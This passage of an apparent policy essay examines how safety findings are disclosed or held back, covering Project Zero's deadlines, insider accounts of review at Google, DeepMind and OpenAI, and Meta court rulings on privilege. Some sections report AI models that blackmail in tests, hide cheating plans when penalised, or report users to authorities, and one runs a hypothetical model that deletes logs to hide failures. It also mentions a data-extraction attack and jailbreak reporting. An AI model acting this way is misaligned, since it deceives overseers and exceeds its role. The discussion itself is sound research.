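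The United States has tried a more direct remedy, a 2007 law that requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. In a 2020 paper in The Lancet, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and at all for 64%. Drug companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, even though they had more money at stake, so much of the lateness probably came from having nobody assigned to file results. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any at the time of the study. The register did let the three researchers identify every late trial and its sponsor.

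### Deadlines in software security

In the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor (the maker of the flawed program) chose when the finder could publish. Members of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, worked that way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to the team's policy explanation (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). The team therefore began giving vendors 90 days, after which it would publish with or without a fix.

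Later versions of the rule allowed for ordinary difficulties. A vendor could get a grace period if it committed to shipping a fix within 14 days of the deadline. From 2021, users also got 30 days to install a fix before the details were published. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw fixed on day 47 and made public on day 77. Up to July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

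In November 2026 the team dropped most of this. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no grace period and no extra time for users to install fixes. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. A few exceptions remain, including flaws that attackers are already using (Google's general policy gives vendors seven days for those) and rare hardware cases like Spectre. The team will still track whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but this no longer affects the publication date.

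Silvanovich's reason is that language models now help attackers find flaws sooner and work out which flaw a fix repairs, so each week of secrecy protects users less. But *SoK* (2026), a November survey of how language models have changed this field, found that the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack had not noticeably shortened. Among flaws that attackers used within 90 days, the median time was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to mid-2026. Attacks may have sped up since July, or the official lists may miss many of them.

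Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut to 30 days would expose users to flaws that nobody could fix in time. They also worried that a strict deadline would pull engineers away from more serious flaws that had no deadline, and that a vendor certain to miss it might stop trying. Project Zero chose the gradual schedule in response to those objections.

### Whether the threat of publication speeds up fixes

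Project Zero's record suggests that disclosure deadlines speed up fixes. Of 1,927 flaws reported since grace periods began in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 in the next 14 days. The team granted the extra time only to vendors who promised a fix within it, which partly explains why so many fixes came in those 14 days. One vendor's response time also fell by 40% over seven years. But Project Zero, which believes in its policy, compiled these figures itself and had no comparable set of flaws without a deadline.

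Software security offers a rough comparison. Ashish Arora and colleagues compared flaws that were already public with flaws that only the vendor knew about, using records from 2001 to 2003. They estimated that disclosure made vendors about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed their publicly available data. In the raw figures, vendors fixed the secret flaws sooner, perhaps because people tend to report the most dangerous ones privately. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that secrecy made fixes about 35% slower, but warned that its model fitted the data poorly.

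That conclusion also looks doubtful because, in the type of model that Shape of Code used, a positive coefficient means that the event, here the fix, arrives sooner. Read that way, the printed coefficients imply that vendors fixed secret flaws of average severity sooner than public ones in 2001 and later in 2003. The reanalysis therefore gives little support to either view. Both analyses also compare publicity with secrecy, whereas a deadline combines 90 days of secrecy with a threat of publication.

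Fixing flaws also depends on capacity. *SoK* reports that vendors had fixed 93% of the flaws Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021. Syzbot, an automated system, immediately posts the faults it finds in the Linux kernel on public mailing lists, yet only 26% were fixed within 90 days. It reports far more faults than Project Zero, many of them minor, to maintainers who are often volunteers. A deadline seems to work best on an organisation that could move faster but has not chosen to, and a large AI company writing up a safety finding fits that description fairly well.

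Since July 2025 Project Zero has also tried announcing each report within about a week. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The aim was to alert companies that build the faulty part into their own products, but the notice also stops anyone from quietly burying a flaw, because the public knows when to expect disclosure.

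### Proposals for flaws in AI models

People who want to adapt this to AI have mostly worked on the earlier step of getting reports to somebody who will read them. Of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, and 18% explicitly recognised flaws specific to AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, and recipients did not pass reports on to others by default. This lack of sharing is a particular problem for AI because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too. A researcher who wants to warn them all must fill in a different form for each company, with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields.

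FLARE-AI is a single form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would let companies and agencies subscribe to reports by topic. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3. The paper also proposes legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules in good faith.

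These proposals would help an outsider who has found a flaw report it to the company. With the deleted logs, the company knows about the problem and outsiders don't. A better reporting form wouldn't help with that, but a fixed date and an early notice might.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the finding was no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

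The US government learned of the weaknesses first. The companies say they reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The government had already alluded to the discoveries on 2 December, when it urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither they nor the government revealed whether the weaknesses break anything or only undermine some assumptions. Much like Grossman's buyer, people online responded to the silence by assuming the worst. They speculated that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which protect much of the internet's traffic, had been broken, and that banks had only days left. The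 joint statement came after a week of this speculation.

It sets no date for publishing the rest. Its only deadline is for the two companies' own systems, which they plan to move to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

The case for ordinary care is strong here. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in July, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic had also just released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. The attack it held back, unlike the two it published, exposed many people. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to hide it, since breaking cryptography is impressive advertising for a model. Even without the details, a hospital can act on the warning and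 start replacing its old encryption now, though it can't tell which systems to replace first.

The missing dates are harder to defend. A rival might learn something from the exact day of a discovery, perhaps which model made it, but the month would give an attacker very little. Without the month, outsiders cannot check whether "promptly" is accurate or work out how long everyone else went unwarned. Ninety days would be far too short to replace cryptography across the internet, but the companies could still have named a day on which they would either publish more or explain why not, without revealing anything about the mathematics.

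### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies have nothing like the FDA's file. Turner could count 22 unpublished negative trials because the file listed all 74 trials. Nobody outside a lab knows how many tests it ran last month, and a lab may run more in a week than a drug company runs in a decade. A register could cover the main tests planned before a launch, but it would miss unplanned findings, such as the deleted logs, and those may well matter most.

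Project Zero's deadline also works because the finder, not the vendor, controls the date. When an AI lab's employee finds a fault in the lab's own model, the finder works for the vendor, so the company sets its own deadline and can quietly extend it. Google offers a partial solution. Project Zero says it reports flaws in Google's own Chrome and Android through the same process an outside researcher would use. An AI company could give its safety researchers similar standing, but it would have to let them publish on a fixed date regardless of its launch schedule.

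And some faults in AI models have no fix. A programmer can usually repair a faulty line of code, but if a model sometimes deletes logs, more training might cut the share of runs where this happens from 3% to 1% without anyone being sure that the behavior is gone. If publication had to wait for a fix, these findings would never be published. Project Zero's new rule avoids this by counting from the date of the report, whether or not there is a fix. But if, after 90 days, a company published a jailbreak that can't be fixed, attackers could keep using it, though publishing a count of deleted logs wouldn't carry that risk.

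## Insider accounts of how research is approved or blocked

AI companies do not publish lists of the papers their staff submit for internal review, so most of what outsiders know about that review comes from people who have been through it. These people name few individual papers, and many of their accounts concern trade secrets or economics rather than safety findings.

### Google in 2020

In December 2020, Reuters reporters Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin described a "sensitive topics" review that Google had introduced that June. Eight current and former employees said it was added to the usual check for material such as trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive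 Topics’* (2020), which carried the Reuters report. VOA Learning English listed other topics, including the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one, shortly before a paper on recommendation systems was published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. According to a Reuters passage quoted in Hasnain's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, the draft had warned that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. This changed the paper's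 substance as well as its tone. Google declined to comment.

Another paper showed that a language model could repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. The researchers removed a passage on the legal risks, and Google published the rest, including the finding.

The Reuters report is the best documented of the press reports on publication review, because Reuters had seen internal webpages, correspondence and drafts. The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper, in the same month, is unusual because both sides argued it in public under their own names. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with colleagues inside and outside the company, argued that ever-larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb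 the prejudices in their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and why they objected. The dispute ended with her leaving Google, which said she had resigned, while she said she had been fired.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, explained the decision in an email that he later made public. He wrote that the authors had given reviewers a day's notice when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Either objection could also apply to a paper Google liked. Gebru's colleagues replied that reviewers routinely approved papers at short notice and did not usually assess literature reviews. If they were right, Google enforced a neutral rule mainly against a paper it disliked. Google could have settled the question by publishing the notice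 periods for a year's worth of approved papers. The paper was published in March 2021, and the dispute almost certainly brought it many more readers.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed approval from several people, and "strategic" papers on generative AI could be held back from publication for six months. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) gives the same details. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked other papers altogether. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s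 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the work it held back included results in which Google's own models did worse and findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's.

| Kind of paper | What the scientists reported | Is it a safety finding? |
|---|---|---|
| New methods for generative AI | Embargo of up to six months | Rarely |
| Comparisons in which Gemini does worse than a rival | Held back | Only if it compares safety |
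| Flaws in a rival's model | At least one paper blocked | Yes |

A company can reasonably keep an invention it paid for to itself for six months, but that is a long time to hold back a safety finding. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in March 2025. If a paper about a fault in 2.0 had been finished on the day that model was released and then embargoed, it would have appeared in June, when many users had already moved on. None of the scientists is reported to have said that DeepMind embargoed a safety paper. But the embargo applies to "strategic" papers, a loose term that could cover a paper on why Gemini misbehaves, since such a paper would probably reveal something about how Google trains it.

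DeepMind reportedly blocked the paper, which described vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because publishing it would have looked hostile. That reason could only apply to findings that reflected badly on ChatGPT, so on this account the decision was suppression. A person close to DeepMind disputed the account. According to a summary on Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind's side cited a responsible disclosure policy, another name for coordinated disclosure. If DeepMind was only waiting for OpenAI to fix the flaw, it was doing what Project Zero does. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the paper's title and the dates when DeepMind told OpenAI about the flaw and OpenAI fixed it. Neither side has made these public.

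DeepMind told the newspaper that it still shares a lot of research. It acknowledged that its policy had changed after its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI research group.

DeepMind had published such work before. In 2023 its researchers and university colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word repeatedly could make it reveal training data, including personal information, as CXOToday reported. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. That supports what DeepMind said about its policy, but the paper came out in the year of the merger and isn't evidence of how reviewers treated later papers.

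Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, worked on both that paper and the 2020 one about memorised text. In March 2025, a month before the Financial Times report, he explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" because DeepMind's leaders did not share his view that research on security flaws should be open by default. He also thought scientific papers should do without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He wrote that he had kept up his publication record only by being willing to force his way through, whatever the rules said.

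His account is the most useful of the DeepMind ones for judging safety findings, because he studies security flaws and signed his name to it. But he gave no examples or lengths of delay, saying he saw no compelling public interest in the specifics, and he was about to join Anthropic, a competitor. He also praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and admitted that Anthropic had given him assurances another researcher might not get, so the account hardly reads as promotion for his new employer. If he is right about the effort it took, a junior colleague with the same result might have given up, and outsiders can learn little from a list of published papers about how easily they passed review.

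The 2026 complaints are more about what DeepMind's staff may say than what they may publish. In November the Washington Post reported that many of them had signed contracts forbidding criticism of the company, even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that two employees described an internal discussion of the clause in which dozens took part. Google answered that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (The A.V. Club) notes that Google had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but not from old ones.

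In August, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles public policy. The move raised fears about the team's independence and access to information. So far, nobody has pointed to a finding that the move delayed.

### OpenAI's economists

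CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) recounts a December 2025 WIRED report, based on four sources, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. At least two people had left the economic research team over this, including Tom Cunningham in September. OpenAI had already placed the team under its global affairs department. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes Cunningham's farewell message, in which he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

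The team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope.

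None of these accounts names a paper that OpenAI blocked or says how long one waited. Nobody can compare the time-saving study with an unwelcome one without knowing that the unwelcome one existed and when its authors finished it. A forecast of lost jobs is also not quite a safety finding, because it describes what may happen when AI works as intended, while the deleted logs are a case of a model misbehaving. The episode is some evidence of how OpenAI's leaders feel about unwelcome research, but an economist who reports to a political strategist is in a different position from a safety researcher who reports to another scientist.

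OpenAI has since brought in outside economists, who join the team part-time and lead their own work. This arrangement would partly answer Cunningham's criticism if the economists are free to publish results the company dislikes.

Miles Brundage's departure a year earlier, in October 2024, bears more directly on safety. He had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most work. He explained that he was leaving because so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, and that he had helped draft OpenAI's own, but that for him they had "become too much". OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). The economists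 had been on Brundage's team until then.

Brundage was describing how much review there was and did not accuse anyone of burying a result. A company under close press scrutiny may well review all its findings more heavily, good and bad, but a researcher with a time-sensitive warning would still have faced the same delay.

### Problems without solutions

Another former policy researcher at OpenAI, speaking anonymously in 2025, said that getting approval had become more cumbersome over the years, and that policy papers were much harder to publish if they described a problem without offering a solution. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message obtained by WIRED that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as raise problems.

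Expecting a finding to come with a remedy can be sensible. A hospital that learns a model deletes its logs is better off if it is also told to keep its own copy. When attackers could use a flaw, coordinated disclosure requires waiting for a fix. Researchers who have to propose a remedy may also think harder about whether the problem is real.

The rule would work badly for warnings, though, if it were a condition of publication. It would delay only unwelcome results, because welcome ones need no solution. The harder a problem is to solve, the longer the rule would delay the finding, and without a deadline it amounts to the arrangement that Project Zero gave up.

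Requiring a remedy before publication would also change what readers learn. Suppose the researcher with the deleted logs spends four months on extra training and gets the rate down from 3% to 1%. She then reports that a new method cuts log deletion by two thirds. Every number is correct, and the paper reads as good news. Meanwhile, customers running the older version have gone four months without knowing that they should keep copies, and a university group that might have found a better remedy in six weeks never heard that one was needed.

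One anonymous person's remark doesn't establish that OpenAI has such a rule. The person was talking about policy papers and said "harder", not "forbidden". In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published a technical paper that would be hard to reconcile with such a rule. They had penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and the model learned to hide the plans while it continued to cheat. They mainly advised developers not to train models this way.

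### Unflattering work that came out

Anthropic's blackmail finding is the usual counterexample to these accounts. The company described the blackmail in the system card for Claude Opus 4, along with a second test in which the model reported its users to the authorities, and this led to headlines that its model "will scheme". Anthropic could have left the blackmail test out, and probably no outsider would have known. Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager at Anthropic, had told Goldman that the company wanted to pressure every lab to improve, in what he called a "race to the top".

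A month later Anthropic published a follow-up in which it tested 16 models from several developers in similar invented scenarios. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also used blackmail, in some cases about as often as Claude. Publishing this helped Anthropic because it showed that other companies' models had the same fault. DeepMind reportedly blocked this kind of paper about rivals' weaknesses because it seemed hostile.

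The original finding was embarrassing for Anthropic, so publishing it is better evidence of openness than publishing a flattering result would be. But Anthropic released it with the launch, alongside stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had. The case shows that Anthropic will publish an embarrassing result when it can also report what it did in response, but not how it treats one that has no remedy and concerns a model already on sale.

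Lab employees also speak in public about how dangerous AI may become. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human extinction is "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about it. Remarks like this do a company little harm, because they describe the whole industry rather than a particular product. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, went further. Weeks before the company's planned stock market listing, he put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic's press office did not block these remarks, if it has the power to do so. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took them for either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing.

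Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have also written papers on AI's dangers with outside scholars. Two of those scholars, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Fortune that labs had often not put safeguards on the models they run internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan and Manning, whom no lab employs, made a more pointed charge than Ibrahim or Hubinger did.

In a 2025 online discussion, a safety researcher at OpenAI wrote that they had never met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to existential risk. A former colleague replied that they had met it on several projects. The researcher then conceded that they had probably been lucky and that, according to people they trusted, the company had blocked others. This exchange is more informative than most of the press reports because it gives two accounts of the same company, both presumably truthful.

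The current OpenAI researcher and a senior researcher at Anthropic also described a more mundane obstacle to publication. The OpenAI researcher said that people there earn more credit for putting a safeguard into a product than for writing a paper about it. The Anthropic researcher said that staff there are generally very free to publish, but that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. He was mainly describing practical work on matters such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, and he did not say that anyone had forbidden its publication. If time is the main obstacle, many findings remain unpublished without ever having reached a reviewer.

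### What nobody has counted

Counts of published safety papers are hard to use as a check on this testimony. In December 2020 Dean said that Google's scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The definitions differ too much for the two counts to show a trend. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists DeepMind teams working on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), resistance to jailbreaks and models that might escape human control, which shows that the company still does and publishes safety research in several areas.

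Even a careful yearly count of published safety papers would not show whether review had become stricter. Suppose a lab's researchers finish 20 safety papers one year and publish 16. The team then triples in size, finishes 60 papers and publishes 30. The number published has nearly doubled, but the share published has dropped from 80% to 50%. The count also gives a paper on a successful defence the same weight as a paper on a failed one.

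The testimony also leaves out how many papers passed review, because reporters don't seek out researchers whose papers were approved within a week. Suppose the seven DeepMind scientists knew of 14 blocked papers between them. That would be 70% of the unflattering papers if the company's researchers had submitted 20 in that time, but only 7% if they had submitted 200.

Researchers who leave over a blocked paper are more likely to talk than those who stay, and some have moved to competitors. Anonymity protects them, but readers can't tell whether a source had one paper rejected or sat on the committee that rejected dozens. Nearly all of the many articles about DeepMind's embargo repeat the Financial Times's reporting, so they don't confirm one another.

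Agreements not to criticise the company, by contrast, make the public record look better than it should. An employee who has signed one can praise the company's review process under their own name, but takes a risk by complaining about it, even anonymously.

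## What court records show about lawyers holding findings back

Google and OpenAI staff gave their accounts mostly from memory, and few could produce documents. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over its emails, chat messages and drafts. Some of the most detailed recent court records of lawyers trying to reshape safety research come from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. These records concern harm to young users of its social products. They show what can happen when lawyers hold findings back, but they don't show that AI companies do this with findings about their models.

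### How a finding becomes evidence

A safety finding is a dated record of what a company knew. In American courts, a company that knew its product was dangerous usually faces greater liability than one that did not. That knowledge can make a reassuring advertisement deceptive, and it can expose the company to punitive damages.

Suppose a hospital uses the older version of the invented coding model, the one that deletes log entries. The model botches a database repair, corrupts patients' records and deletes the evidence, and the hospital sues. If its lawyers obtain a memo from the previous March that reads "the version our customers have hides its failures in 3% of runs", they have most of their case.

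The company's lawyer can foresee this when she first reads the draft. She might ask the researcher to finish the work for the legal department. She might narrow the question to the new model, which nobody has bought yet. She might soften "hides its failures" to "omits some log entries", which could well be more accurate, since nobody knows why the model omits them. Or she might advise stopping the study, which is the hardest step to reverse because a court can order a company to produce an early draft but not the results of tests it never ran.

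### What a company can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege covers a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers only when their purpose is legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to exchanges with ordinary employees as well as top managers. The privilege belongs to the company, so a researcher cannot give it up on her own.

Calling something a legal matter does not make it privileged. In a copyright case about Meta's AI training data, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected redactions to entries by an employee who was not a lawyer. He had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but the court found that he was just carrying out a business compliance policy.

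The work-product rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare for litigation. An opponent who badly needs the facts in it can sometimes get them, but the lawyers' own thinking has much stronger protection. In *Facebook, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al* (2022), the judge ordered Facebook to produce factual information from its investigation of another company, but allowed it to redact legal advice and anything that revealed its lawyers' or employees' "mental impressions".

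Since neither rule protects the underlying facts, the hospital's lawyers can ask the researcher under oath how often the model deleted log entries, even if they cannot demand the email in which she told a lawyer about it. But the hospital has to sue first and know enough to ask the question. A hospital still deciding whether to buy the model has no such right.

Privilege also has a crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) sets out the test used in D.C. The party seeking the documents must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud, and that the client misused the advice. D.C. courts also apply the exception to other misconduct that undermines the legal process.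 Some courts elsewhere require more than probable cause.

### The tobacco precedent

The tobacco industry used lawyers this way decades ago. In 1995 Peter Hanauer and colleagues described in the medical journal JAMA how the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had routed scientific reports through its lawyers so it could claim privilege over them. In 1998 a Minnesota court applied the crime-fraud exception and made tobacco companies release about 39,000 documents. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler found that tobacco companies had improperly used privilege to conceal research on smoking and health.

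Outside scientists studied smokers without the industry's help and established that smoking causes lung cancer long before those documents came out. Outside researchers cannot study an unreleased AI model without its developer's help.

### Meta's four documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 for allegedly violating consumer protection law. The papers Meta handed over included four sets of messages in which its researchers discussed what lawyers had told them. Meta later demanded the messages back, claiming privilege. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already fighting a large federal case over teenagers' mental health.

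Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately and described them in her order of 23 October 2025. Two relayed advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use that material. A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and a fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation to executives about the harmful content teenagers were seeing. Williams wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

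The judge found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability, and ruled that the company could not claim privilege. She added in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had actually done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

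Meta won on a different point. In 2021 its president of global affairs publicly denied that the company commissioned research and then hid it. The District argued that Meta could not make this denial and also withhold messages suggesting otherwise. Williams disagreed because the executive had not revealed any legal advice, and the District had not shown that the statement was meant to gain an advantage in court. Under this ruling, a company can deny hiding research and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research confidential.

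Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handled disputes over evidence in the federal case, found no destruction of evidence. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Researchers had discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST, but "ultimately" had not changed the language in question. The slides for executives did change, but earlier versions of all these papers still existed, so anyone with both versions could see the changes. Kang ordered Meta to give the plaintiffs the earlier versions it had not already given them.

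The Los Angeles court went further, holding that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes this ruling in support of Meta.

Williams had meanwhile refused to reconsider, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026). In July the District's highest court declined to overturn her orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). This endorsement was limited, since the court would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably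 foreclosed" her conclusion.

| Court | Date | Did privilege protect the messages? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court | October 2025 | No | Probable cause that Meta used the advice to obscure its liability |
| Federal court in California | January 2026 | Yes | The earlier drafts survived, and Meta had to produce them |
| Los Angeles Superior Court | January 2026 | Yes | No showing that Meta destroyed or concealed evidence |
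| D.C. Court of Appeals | July 2026 | No | The record did not clearly rule out the lower court's finding |

Withholding a finding on a lawyer's advice can be lawful and still be suppression. The California judges considered whether Meta's opponents could still get the evidence, not whether anyone outside Meta could have used the research sooner. At least two and a half years passed between the messages and Kang's order to produce the earlier drafts. Under the Los Angeles ruling, a lawyer can advise a company to keep a finding from the public indefinitely, and that advice is privileged.

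Nobody would advise removing a passage that helped the company, so advice to remove one because investigators could use it fails the test of whether a welcome result would be treated the same way. But on Kang's account the wording stayed in the proposal, so the advice seems not to have worked there. The edited slides are more worrying because their audience was the executives who could have acted on them. How much the edits mattered depends on what the original slides said.

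### The case for the lawyers

The Chamber and NetChoice, which represent businesses, argue that companies need to ask lawyers about legal risk without fearing that their questions will become evidence. They say that if courts can remove privilege whenever advice makes a company harder to sue, most advice about risk is open to disclosure. Employees might then stop asking lawyers and censor their own writing. That could be worse for AI safety, since a researcher who fears her memo will become evidence may never write it, leaving no draft for a court to recover.

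They also defend the editing of drafts. A junior employee may write that something "is negligence" without knowing what the word means in law, or present a guess as the company's conclusion. Years later, a jury might read either statement as a confession. Corporate lawyers have a guide to preventing this, called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

This is a good defence of changing "hides its failures" to "omits some log entries", but a much weaker one of removing the 3% figure, because the figure is neither a guess nor a legal conclusion. A careful lawyer would also correct exaggerated good news. If her department keeps its comments on drafts that report good news as well as bad, someone with access to the files could check whether she does.

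The business groups have a stronger complaint about Williams's procedure. She refused to consider sworn statements that the federal court later considered, including Meta's evidence that its lawyers had never told the employees in those chats to delete or alter research data, results or conclusions. Statements from a company's own employees are not neutral, but these were directly relevant to whether Meta had misused the advice.

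In August 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw the federal case, took a narrower view of what counts as legal advice. She said a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were business advice, which privilege did not protect. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her example of a lawyer who tells a researcher to change report A, which the company then publishes in revised form as A1. The lawyer's message may be privileged, but the researcher can still testify about what was in A. If other judges follow her, privilege would protect much less of the ongoing safety research that AI companies route through their legal departments.

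### Testimony about virtual reality

Gonzalez Rogers was ruling on whether Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, could testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. He had already made similar allegations to the US Senate. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to users, including children using its virtual-reality products. Five other current and former employees joined his disclosure.

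According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the group alleged that after Congress scrutinised Meta in 2021, the company had its lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research. They said the legal team wanted "plausible deniability". Cayce Savage, who led research on youth safety in virtual reality, testified that Meta told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. If that is accurate, Meta went further than editing reports and prevented the evidence from being collected.

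The most specific allegation concerns an interview in Germany, in which a teenage boy told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger sibling on Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the written report left out the boy's specific allegations, according to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025).

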